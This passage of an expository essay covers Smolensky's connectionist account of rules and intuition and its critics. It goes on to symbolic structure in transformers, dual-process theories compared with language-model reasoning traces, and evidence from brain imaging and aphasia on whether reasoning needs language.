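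The account of S-knowledge leaves open how a network could store an instruction after one hearing, as a person can, when networks normally learn through many small adjustments. Smolensky suggests that learning a language prepares the network for every well-formed sentence, so that hearing one only has to turn a possible stable state into an actual one. He says nobody knows whether this can work. The rest of the loop depends on storing rules quickly, since a rule that took hundreds of repetitions to store would have no advantage over practice.

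### How accurately rules describe a network

Smolensky makes a claim about precision that separates his position from most others in the debate. Take a network that performs some task and a conventional computer that runs a symbolic program for the same task, and describe both at the conceptual level. How well the descriptions match depends on the task:

$$\text{network}_{\text{conceptual}} \approx \text{computer}_{\text{conceptual}} \quad \text{(conscious rule application)}$$

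$$\text{network}_{\text{conceptual}} \sim \text{computer}_{\text{conceptual}} \quad \text{(intuition)}$$

Here $\approx$ means that the two are equal to a good approximation, and $\sim$ means that they are equal only to a crude one. A list of the rules for the coffee machine describes fairly accurately what somebody following them does and in what order. For an expert, the same list describes roughly what she achieves but not how. Smolensky thinks that a complete and precise account of intuition has to be given at the level of the units.

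Smolensky's best illustration is a small network he built with Mary Riley to answer questions about one electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistor increases. Some units represent changes in current, voltage and resistance, and others represent combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. To answer a question, the network updates its units hundreds of times. Groups of these updates amount to decisions about parts of the answer, and the decisions occur in essentially the same order in which a rule-based program would draw its conclusions.

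Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the correct answer, as if it contained Ohm's law. But it contains only many soft constraints, each of which the others can override. With too little time, or with contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can. A simple logical system, by contrast, can derive anything once it accepts a contradiction, and may derive nothing if it has too little information.

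Smolensky compares this with classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws describe large, slow objects extremely well, although quantum theory implies that no object obeys them exactly. Similarly, symbolic rules would describe a network well under certain conditions, and a theory of the network should explain what those conditions are and why the rules hold there. For the circuit network, one condition is unlimited time. For networks in general, he also lists non-overlapping stored patterns and a very large number of units.

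He calls this relation refinement and contrasts it with implementation. When a phone implements the Java Virtual Machine, a description in Java instructions is exact because engineers designed the lower level to make it so. Under refinement, the lower level guarantees only that the higher-level description is approximately right, and only within limits.

The comparison with physics shows, as Smolensky intended, that a higher-level theory can be useful and explanatory without being exactly true, but it does not show that this holds for minds. Physicists can derive Newton's laws from deeper theories, whereas Smolensky had a network for one circuit, with its expertise built in by hand. In his commentary, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick also doubted that the brain has an exact formal description at any level, and thought it more important to ask which level gives the most insight. Smolensky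 replied that precision matters too, because researchers can use it to decide whether to copy symbolic programs into networks or design something new.

### Mere implementation?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thoughts must have parts that recur in other thoughts. Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. In a symbolic system, this is because both thoughts use the same three symbols in different arrangements. In their commentary on Smolensky's article, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine described the dilemma that networks then seem to face. Either such parts play no role in explaining what the network does, and any appearance of structure is an accident, or they do play a role, and the network is implementing a symbolic system, so psychologists can leave the details to engineers.

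Smolensky's reply uses an example that Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for coffee, with features such as hot liquid and a burnt smell. But it also includes brown liquid touching porcelain, which would be missing if the starting point had been a can of coffee. So the network has a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single one. They are similar enough to affect later processing in similar ways, so "coffee" helps explain what the network does, but only approximately.

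This is a good answer for intuition, since it describes a part that helps explain behavior without being a symbol in the strict sense. Smolensky concedes much more about conscious rule-following. The philosopher William Bechtel asked how people could manipulate symbols at all if networks never implement symbolic processes. Smolensky answered that his denial applied only to the intuitive processor, and that he had devoted a section of the article to implementing the rule interpreter. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore accept a good deal of his account of step-by-step verbal reasoning. But they would expect more symbol manipulation beneath each step, while Smolensky says the processes that retrieve and understand a rule do not themselves follow rules.

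### Do the symbols exist?

Stephen Stich, another philosopher who commented on the article, thought Smolensky had not gone far enough. In the eighteenth century, scientists explained heat as the flow of an elastic fluid called caloric, and their theory made increasingly accurate predictions. When a better theory explained heat as the motion of molecules, scientists concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich argued that if networks give the accurate account of the mind, we should likewise conclude that mental symbols do not exist. Suppose somebody retrains a network to answer "no" instead of "yes" to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" A symbolic theorist would describe this as adding a negation to a stored sentence. But retraining changes weights throughout the network, and usually no identifiable group of units represents the proposition both before and after.

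Smolensky replies that the history of heat supports him. Scientists abandoned caloric but kept thermodynamics, the large-scale theory of heat, and the theory of molecules explained why thermodynamics works. Symbols might similarly turn out to be real but more abstract than people supposed.

Stich grants that there is no agreed test for when a new theory shows that the things in an old one don't exist. His example also concerns a belief stored in the weights. It fits a rule that isn't in use, which is only a disposition of the connections, but it fits a recalled rule much less well, because the loop requires the whole rule to stay active as a distinct pattern until the language system has carried it out.

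Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton, also philosophers, took the opposite side from Stich. They held that the brain may contain a symbolic system and a subsymbolic one, equally real. The two could work side by side, as when a person plays the piano with one hand while stirring coffee with the other. One process could do both jobs, as when a single arm movement both signals a turn and greets a friend. Or the brain could do one thing by doing another, as when a person enters into a contract by signing her name. They thought this last model was the best, with the brain manipulating symbols by doing what a network does. They saw nothing "mere" about discovering this. They also thought the lower level need not always be the more basic one in an explanation. To understand why a child moves his hand, head and mouth as he does, it helps to know that he is trying to eat jelly with a spoon. Similarly,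 a clumsy piece of reasoning may make sense only in light of what the thinker was trying to work out.

Smolensky agreed that if symbols emerge from a network, they exist. But he could not see how the comparison with a contract would work. A signature takes effect because other people recognise it and act accordingly. Symbols in the brain would similarly need some system that recognises the relevant activity and acts on it, and he asked whether Woodfield and Morton meant this.

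Smolensky's own loop seems to contain such a system. When the employee's memory recreates "empty the tray", her language system interprets the pattern as an instruction and follows it. The rule is more than an observer's summary, because another part of the network responds to its content. Intuitive processing has no obvious counterpart to this, so its symbolic description may well be only a summary. Smolensky gives no direct evidence that brains work as he proposes, but if they do, the language system's response to the rule is a better reason to believe in the higher level than the precision of the match.

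### Symbols inside transformers

Smolensky returned to the question once networks could handle language. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that transformers outperform every symbolic program at language, where critics had expected networks to fail. Smolensky's team designed a transformer by hand instead of examining a trained one, so that they would know what every connection in it does.

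The network must pick up a pattern from one example and apply it to new material, an ability called in-context learning. The example might pair "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the network should then produce "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The researchers focus on versions made of random symbols, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

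Smolensky's team writes the solution as a production system, a set of rules that each specify an action to take when a condition holds. A condition can only check whether certain variables have certain values, and an action can only write new values. Software translates these rules first into a program for a symbolic version of a transformer, with queries, keys and values made of symbols, and then into the numerical weights of a network. This network is a slightly modified transformer that uses only attention, in a discrete form. The team also showed that their rule language is Turing universal, meaning that it can in principle express any computation a computer can perform.

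The rules here are built into the weights, so nothing has to understand them, unlike the rules in the 1987 loop, which were sentences that the network remembered and understood. The network also matches the symbolic program exactly, so it implements the program in the strict sense that Smolensky had refused to accept for intuition. The result proves that a transformer of this type can process symbols, but Smolensky and colleagues say they have not explained how trained models do it. They think that finding the same mechanisms in trained models would vindicate symbolic theory.

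A sequel looks inside trained models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky as one of the four authors, ask how a vector can record who did what to whom. If a network simply added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", "dogs chase cats" would give the same total. Smolensky had proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation, which combines each word with its role before adding. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), and that the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). The tensor product, written $\otimes$, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, gives

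$$\text{cats} \otimes \text{subject} + \text{dogs} \otimes \text{object} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{dogs} \otimes \text{subject} + \text{cats} \otimes \text{object} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for the words and the columns for the roles, so the two sentences now differ. In a real network the vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody could read the structure off by eye. The researchers therefore fit an equation to the network's own vectors,

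$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for an item, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result. They then put the vectors from the equation into the network in place of its own and see whether it still gives the same output.

The equation largely works, both in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven large language models. The team studied one of these models, GPT-OSS-20b, more closely on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They edited its vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for combinations the team had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as a subject when the word had appeared only in other roles.

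The edits are the most persuasive part, because an equation could fit the vectors closely and still describe structure that the model never uses. The findings also somewhat challenge Smolensky's 1988 account, in which fluent language was a leading example of something that symbols describe only crudely. In these models, a symbolic description of the vectors is a good approximation even for fluent language. But the equation replaces only the process that builds the vectors, and does not describe how the rest of the network computes the answer from them. McCoy and colleagues have thus found symbolic structure in the activations, without showing that the network interprets rules one at a time.

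## Are fast and slow thinking two systems or two levels?

Smolensky divided the mind into a rule interpreter and an intuitive processor. Since the 1970s, psychologists have similarly distinguished slow, deliberate thinking from fast, intuitive thinking, largely to explain why so many people make the same mistakes on the same problems. They call their accounts dual-process theories.

In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost a dollar and ten cents, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think at once of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ cents, then

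$$x + (x + 100) = 110$$

so $2x = 10$ and the ball costs 5 cents. In the traditional explanation, a fast process produces "10 cents", and people reach "5 cents" only if a slower process steps in and corrects it.

The slower process might be a separate system in the brain, or it might be something people do with their fast processes. In the second case, fast and slow thinking are two levels of one system, like the Java machine and the phone it runs on.

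### Two systems

In *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, Steven Sloman (1996) argued for separate systems. One associates things that are similar or have occurred close together in time. The other applies rules to symbols, including variables, so it can treat any pair of prices in the same way. The two systems can produce different answers to the same problem at the same time. The answer "10 cents" might still seem right to somebody who has just done the algebra, and Sloman took such contradictory beliefs as evidence for two systems.

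In their reply, *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) objected that the distinction was too loose and that sharpening it would require explicit models of both kinds of processing. They also questioned the evidence from contradictory beliefs, which is hard to get because a person who seems to hold two beliefs at once may be switching quickly between them.

By 2004 Stanovich had counted 23 dual-process theories, most with their own labels and lists of features. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, try to rescue the idea from these lists by separating the features that define each type of processing from those that merely tend to accompany it:

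| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs autonomously, with little demand on working memory | Needs working memory and can keep suppositions apart from beliefs |
| Typical features | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based |

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Cognitive decoupling, Stanovich's term for keeping suppositions apart from beliefs, lets a person test the answer "10 cents" by supposing it is right, adding up the prices and rejecting it.

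The features typical of each type often don't occur together. People can apply rules quickly and carelessly, which is still Type 2, and a rule practised for years can become Type 1. Intuition is often right, especially when a person has had a lot of practice and nobody is trying to exploit them, and deliberation can go wrong. Serial order is also only a typical feature of Type 2 thinking. Evans attributes it to the use of working memory, whereas Dennett attributed it to conversation and Smolensky to the language system.

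Evans and Stanovich now avoid the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2", because Type 1 covers many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to overlearned habits. But they still think a real difference in type implies distinct cognitive and neural systems, even if there are more than two.

### Two levels

Keith Frankish, whose theory of a layered mind resembles Dennett's Joycean machine, rejects that last step. He thinks slow reasoning is an activity in which people manipulate symbols learned from their culture, such as words, numerals and diagrams, on paper or in imagination. This breaks a hard problem into pieces that fast processing can solve.

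Long division is an unusually visible case of slow reasoning built from fast steps. To divide 952 by 7, a child asks how many sevens go into 9, writes 1 and carries the remainder of 2. Seven goes into 25 three times with 4 left over, and into 42 six times, so the answer is 136. She answers each small question from memory, and she also relies on fast processing to read the numerals, know what to do next and recognise when she has finished. Frankish thinks most slow reasoning works this way, but usually with inner speech or mental images instead of written numerals.

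Strasser, presenting Frankish's work, describes the two minds as levels of organisation. On this view, the newer mind is a virtual one, created when culturally transmitted habits restructure the activities of the older one. The theory explains why slow reasoning takes up working memory, which has to hold the words or images, and why people can report the steps of their reasoning. Slow reasoning would still use additional brain resources, since language, perception and working memory all contribute.

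The philosopher Peter Carruthers raised the difficulty that if slow reasoning consists of actions, such as saying "the ball costs 5 cents" to oneself, it seems to contain no beliefs or decisions of its own, because saying something is not the same as believing it. Frankish replies that slow reasoning does contain beliefs, but that they are virtual, and that beliefs and desires at the fast level partly realise them. For example, somebody who has said the sentence may then treat the price as settled because, at the fast level, he wants to stick to what he has worked out. The reply is plausible, but it implies that the sentence would not express a belief if he then carried on as though he hadn't said it.

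### Could one process do it all?

Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so one theory can cover both. Their example was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In 1983 experiments by Evans and two colleagues, 71% of participants accepted the invalid argument that if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% with a believable conclusion and 56% with an unbelievable one. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer interpreted these results as a conflict between two rules, with no need for two kinds of process.

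Evans and Stanovich concede that a conflict shows only that two things influence the answer, and that anything a computer can model follows rules in some sense, though they say the second point is irrelevant to how many mechanisms there are. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which people have to answer quickly or remember something else at the same time. Under these conditions, people's logic gets worse and their belief bias gets stronger. If the conditions only made the task harder, people would guess more, and the influence of both logic and belief should weaken. In brain imaging studies, different regions are also active when people answer from logic than when they answer from belief.

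*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, replies that their final model looks much like the single process they oppose. This criticism has some force, because a single process that tried the easiest cue first and moved on to harder ones if time allowed would also rely more on belief under time pressure. The imaging results are harder for a one-process theory to explain, but they don't favour two systems over two levels, because Frankish would also expect extra brain regions to be active when somebody talks himself through a problem.

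Another of their arguments concerns what people say about their own reasoning. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants choose the cards that could show whether the rule is false. The right choice is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 3 could. Only about 10% of people choose this pair. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them.

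People who solve such problems can usually explain how, but Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who has said they chose a card because the rule mentions it. People who chose the 3 give a logical argument for it instead. So a person can state a chain of reasoning that had no part in producing the answer. Such an explanation is inaccurate, unlike a redescription of the process that did produce the answer.

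### Logic without deliberation

The traditional explanation of the bat-and-ball problem assumes that only slow thinking can reach the correct answer. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) calls this assumption exclusivity and argues that the evidence no longer supports it.

In the most direct tests, participants answer each problem twice. They first give whatever answer comes to mind, under a deadline and often while holding something else in memory, and then see the problem again with no time limit. If exclusivity holds, people who finish with "5 cents" should have started with "10 cents". Some do, but most people who finish with the right answer gave it the first time. In another large study, by Lawson and colleagues, limiting deliberation reduced accuracy on a range of classic problems only from 62% to 52%. Even people who get such problems wrong tend to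 be slower and less confident than they are on versions without a tempting wrong answer, as if they had partly registered the conflict.

An experiment on belief bias in *When fast logic meets slow belief* supports the same conclusion. Participants judged either whether a conclusion followed logically or whether it was believable. When logic and belief disagreed, accuracy on the believability judgments fell by 12 percentage points, though logic should hardly affect these judgments if it were always slow. Accuracy on the logical judgments fell more, by 20 points, but an earlier experiment in the series had found the opposite pattern.

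De Neys acknowledges that no experiment can rule out brief deliberation by a hurried participant. He also raises a problem that does not depend on the data. In the model that Evans and Stanovich prefer, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing sometimes intervenes, so something must trigger Type 2. If the trigger is a conflict between the default and Type 2's own answer, Type 2 must already have been running before it was triggered. Sloman's model avoids this problem because both systems always run. But then people would deliberate even on problems that intuition could handle, and they would have to wait for the slow answer to know whether it agreed with the fast one.

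In his own solution, fast processing produces intuitions of both kinds, measures the uncertainty between them, and starts deliberation if that uncertainty is high enough. Frankish accepts this and adds that fast processing produces every step of the deliberation.

De Neys says his argument is neutral on whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and the argument does not establish Frankish's view. But it removes one reason to believe in a separate slow system, namely that only such a system could produce the logical answer.

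### Quick answers from language models

A language model's immediate answer could be called Type 1 and its reasoning trace Type 2. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, using models that are now long out of date. They compared producing each word to System 1, and described the text as an external short-term memory that lets a model do something like System 2 reasoning.

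They tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models on new problems, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. The 150 mathematical problems included 50 of the bat-and-ball type. The remaining answers in the table's two columns were wrong in some other way:

| | Correct | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
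| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the question, so they rarely gave the intuitive answer. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave it more often than people did, and answered in a few words. The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out some reasoning before answering, which seems to fit the mapping neatly.

Hagendorff and colleagues then changed whether the models wrote out their reasoning. When told to use algebra, GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote out steps every time. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its intuitive answers fell from 80% to 29%, though many of its attempts at algebra went wrong in new ways. Telling the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer removed the written reasoning but had a much smaller effect on accuracy. ChatGPT-4's correct answers fell from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5 showed no significant change.

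So the later models did not need written steps for most of these problems. Practice may explain this, as it does for Type 1 processing in people. When the prompt included 30 solved bat-and-ball problems before a new one, GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on that type rose from 0% to 78% without any written steps. De Neys reports something similar in people who get the answer right the first time.

Later studies of the same generation of models had mixed results. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) found that models and people both did better on syllogisms and Wason's card task when the content supported the logic. But *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) found that most of the models' wrong answers to classic bias problems were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 showed human-like biases most often, but in only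 21.7% of its responses.

Whether a trace helps also depends on the task. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models a task in which they gathered uncertain evidence and then drew a conclusion from it. Extended reasoning was the main difference between strong and weak models. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks where thinking makes people worse. The models also did much worse with a trace on three of these tasks, by up to 36.3 percentage points, but results on others were mixed. The largest gap is between two different models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, so the trace may not account for all of it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that slow thinking hurt performance on very complex questions about what one person believes another believes, and that extra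 effort had no significant effect on simpler ones.

Evans and Stanovich deny that Type 2 processing is always correct, so their account allows for deliberation that sometimes hurts. The features they use to define the two types are a better test of the mapping than accuracy is. A forward pass is autonomous in their sense because it runs the same way on whatever text it receives, whether it is writing part of a trace or an immediate answer. The difference is only in the text, since a trace accumulates intermediate results and can serve as a working memory. A trace can also contain a supposition, such as "if the ball cost 10 cents, the total would be $1.20", followed by its rejection. This looks like decoupling, though the wording alone cannot establish that the network keeps the supposition separate from what it treats as true.

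### Trace length and thinking time

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, also compared how long people took on seven kinds of task with how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 used in its reasoning traces. They counted tokens because a model's running time depends heavily on the computer. DeepSeek-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. According to MIT News, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and a set of visual puzzles called ARC took the most.

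*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. The within-task correlation is better evidence because it compares problems of the same kind. The across-task correlation rests on a handful of averages and would be high for almost any system that found sums easy and ARC puzzles hard.

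Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that nobody had shown that the extra tokens help the model solve problems. They varied the length of traces from another model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in one condition removed the traces altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, although people take longer to add double-digit numbers. They suggested that models simply learn in training to write more about problems that look hard.

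Another critic, Dujmović, compared people and models to a bird and a car, whose behaviour may be correlated even though they work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how people and models match effort to problems, not in the steps they use to solve them. Narrowing the claim this way is reasonable, but such a similarity cannot show that a trace is Type 2 processing, because that is a claim about how the answer is produced.

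Hu and Wang tested two sizes of GPT-OSS on six of the tasks, at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The correlations with human times were almost identical at every setting. Hu and Wang interpret this as a sign that models learn in training how much to write about each problem. However, the setting barely changed the length of the traces, particularly in arithmetic, so the experiment was unlikely to find a difference.

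Their analysis of arithmetic is more informative. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as with and without carrying, and the harder sums produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slows people down when a sum is written in numerals but not when it is written in words, and the larger model's traces followed the same pattern. A general habit of writing more about harder-looking questions would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern.

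They also describe an earlier experiment in which small models learned to imitate the traces of models trained by reinforcement learning. The imitators still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original models. If the correlation came merely from copying long solutions to hard problems, the imitators should have matched human times more closely.

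In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) looked for problems whose difficulty isn't apparent from their form. He gave 120 people the beginning and end of short stories and asked which of two events better explained what happened between them. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but it can't be deduced using a rule of logic.

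There were 160 such items, and each participant saw 40. After Arthur allowed for the length of the text, the trace lengths of all seven reasoning models still correlated with human times, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the remaining variation. The same items were also hard for both people and models. People averaged 82.5% on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8%, slightly below chance, on the items it got wrong.

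Arthur included one model without special training in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, and told it to think step by step. Its correlation of 0.20 was not reliably different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. So some of the match may come from ordinary training on human text, without a distinct mode of reasoning.

### One network, two kinds of answer

Developers have built both arrangements that psychologists argue about. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, GPT-5 sends simple requests to a fast model and complex ones to a deeper reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 is a single hybrid model whose scores in mathematics, coding and science rise when it is allowed more thinking. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max". A reader could not tell from the replies alone whether one network or two had written them.

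The hybrid models produce both quick and deliberate answers with one network, which weakens any inference from two patterns of human answers to two systems in the brain. People may still have two systems, since evolution may have produced specialised circuits that engineers did not need, and only evidence about brains can settle that. Processing in a hybrid model can also differ between quick and deliberate answers, even though the weights are shared, because the activations depend on the text and reinforcement learning may have strengthened patterns that occur mainly in reasoning traces.

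A hybrid model is also a concrete example of part of Frankish's proposal. It produces each token of the trace, including the marker that ends it, with the same kind of forward pass that would produce a quick answer, so no separate system has to decide when to stop deliberating. The decision to start deliberating often fits De Neys's proposal less well, because a user or software may make it beforehand.

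The line between an immediate answer and a deliberate one is less clear in models than it looks. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports tests on mathematical proofs that a computer could check. A model solved 36.4% of one set of problems when it skipped the reasoning trace and had several attempts at each, compared with 34.8% when it wrote the full trace and had one attempt. Skipping the trace used about a quarter as many tokens in total, even with the extra attempts. Those attempts explain some of this result. But a proof is itself a sequence of steps written one token at a time, so the model still reasoned serially in its output when it skipped the trace.

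Frankish counts written steps as slow reasoning only if they help to solve the problem. The traces that Vankov and colleagues removed may not have met this condition, because removing them had little effect on accuracy, although they were long, serial and in plain English. The steps that GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote for algebra problems are more likely to have met it, because the model solved more than five times as many problems with the steps as without them.

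## How much human reasoning is done in language?

Dennett, Smolensky and Frankish all give words a large part in step-by-step thinking, but a serial process need not be verbal. A chess player can work through a line of moves by picturing the board. Serial reasoning could consist of language, use it as a tool, or only be reported in it. If reasoning consists of inner sentences, people who lose their language should lose the ability to reason. If language is a tool, they should find some tasks harder. If language is only used to report reasoning, blocking a person's inner speech should not affect how well they think.

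### What the language areas do during reasoning

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that language mainly serves to pass thoughts from one person to another. Much of their evidence concerns the language network, a set of connected areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas are active when people listen, read, speak or write. They respond more to sentences than to lists of words, and more to real words than to made-up ones, so they seem to process both grammar and meaning.

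Researchers can locate the brain's language network in each volunteer with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and then measure its activity during other tasks. If people reason in sentences, this network should be active when they reason. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it is largely "silent" while people do mathematics, read computer code or work out what somebody else believes.

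Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this to logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanning groups of 17 to 23 healthy adults. In one task, volunteers saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to find the rule. For example, [5, 7] became [7, 5, 7] and [6, 8] became [8, 6, 8], so the rule might be to copy the last number to the front. In the control condition, the researchers gave them the rule and they only had to apply it.

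Another task used syllogisms, short arguments whose conclusion volunteers had to judge. An easy one runs: if the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow. In a harder one, the block is yellow, so it is not large. The words are nearly the same, but people find the second inference more difficult. The third task used patterns of shapes. For each task, the researchers measured how much more the language network responded to the demanding version than to the easier one:

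| Comparison | Extra response in the language network | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | Yes |
| Finding a rule against applying one | 0.26 | Yes |
| Hard against easy syllogisms | −0.04 | No |
| Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 | No |

The language network did respond slightly when people were finding a rule, though no more than when they read made-up words. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports a similar exception in a nonverbal task about the meaning of events.

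The syllogism results need more careful interpretation because the network responded strongly to both the easy and the hard ones, since people had to read them. Subtracting the response to easy syllogisms from the response to hard ones removes whatever they share, including any inner speech that both prompted equally. But people who solved the hard ones by talking them through would presumably need more words, and the scans show no sign of this.

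Kean and colleagues suggest that the language system works out the structure of the sentences and passes it to other areas, which do the logic. In support, the network responded just as much to a syllogism about a "tep" that was "ag" as to one about a large block, as if people treated the words as variables. This would change Smolensky's account of the coffee machine. The employee's language system would still interpret "if the red light is on, empty the tray", but a different system would conclude that the tray needs emptying.

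### Reasoning after language loss

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs. To learn that, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people with severe aphasia who can still do mathematics, reason about causes and understand what others think.

Kean and colleagues tested two such people, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50. Both have extensive damage to the language areas and score at or barely above chance on several tests of grammar. Given "The diver splashed the dolphin", they have trouble telling who splashed whom. Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, which is in line with people without brain damage. On a standard test of picking the missing piece of a pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which is 2.3 and 1.8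 standard deviations above average for their ages.

Two people is a small sample, but if reasoning required grammar, no one could reason without it. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, intact language doesn't guarantee intact reasoning either, since people with some genetic conditions, such as Williams syndrome, have an intellectual disability but close to typical language.

Other patients have trouble with both language and reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) reports poor reasoning in people with aphasia and in people whose language developed late. In reply, Kean and colleagues make the good point that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas with different functions, so the two problems can occur together even if neither causes the other. A single clear case of preserved reasoning is stronger evidence about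 whether reasoning needs language than many cases of joint damage, although the joint cases are compatible with language helping reasoning.

Another objection is that people may use language to solve puzzles that contain no words. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025), a brain-imaging study of people whose first language is a sign language, points out that psychologists classify tests as verbal or non-verbal by the material they present. In one supposedly non-verbal test, people put pictures in order to make a story, and they may well tell themselves the story while doing it. This objection somewhat weakens the evidence from scans of healthy volunteers, but it applies much less to S.A. and G.S., who could hardly have relied on sentences they cannot understand.

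People who have lost grammar to aphasia may still have some words. In a small pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants said they often spoke to themselves silently, and one described seeing words as if on a teleprompter. Someone without grammar might use a remembered word as a label, which would give language a much smaller role than reasoning in sentences does.

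### Blocking inner speech

To find out whether inner speech helps people who have it, psychologists try to stop it. In the usual method, articulatory suppression, a person repeats a syllable or word aloud while doing another task. If the repetition makes the task harder, inner speech was presumably helping.

In one such task, people switch between adding and subtracting. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, summarise earlier experiments in which suppression made people worse at this when they had to remember which operation came next, but not when a symbol or colour showed it. The sums were the same in both conditions, so suppression interfered with keeping track of the sequence. This fits the idea that people use inner speech to remind themselves what to do ("now subtract"), which is the kind of self-prompting Dennett had in mind.

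One problem with this method is that repeating a syllable can be distracting simply because it is an extra task. Kean and colleagues say that researchers need to compare it with an equally difficult non-verbal task and show that the verbal task reliably impairs performance more. Many studies have not done this. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) adds that the tasks vary widely and that it is not always obvious which one to choose.

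Kean and colleagues also object that repeating syllables occupies the areas that plan and perceive speech sounds, which are separate from the language network. Interference would therefore be weak evidence about whether people think with words and grammar. This objection is right as an argument against reasoning in sentences, but it does little to weaken Dennett's account, because his loop runs through the systems for speaking and hearing. A person who mutters "230" to remember it has to be able to repeat the sound but needs very little grammar.

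### People with little inner speech

Some people say they rarely talk to themselves silently. Nedergaard and Lupyan call the absence of inner speech anendophasia. From 1,037 people who filled in a questionnaire about their thinking, they recruited 47 with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores, and gave them four tasks.

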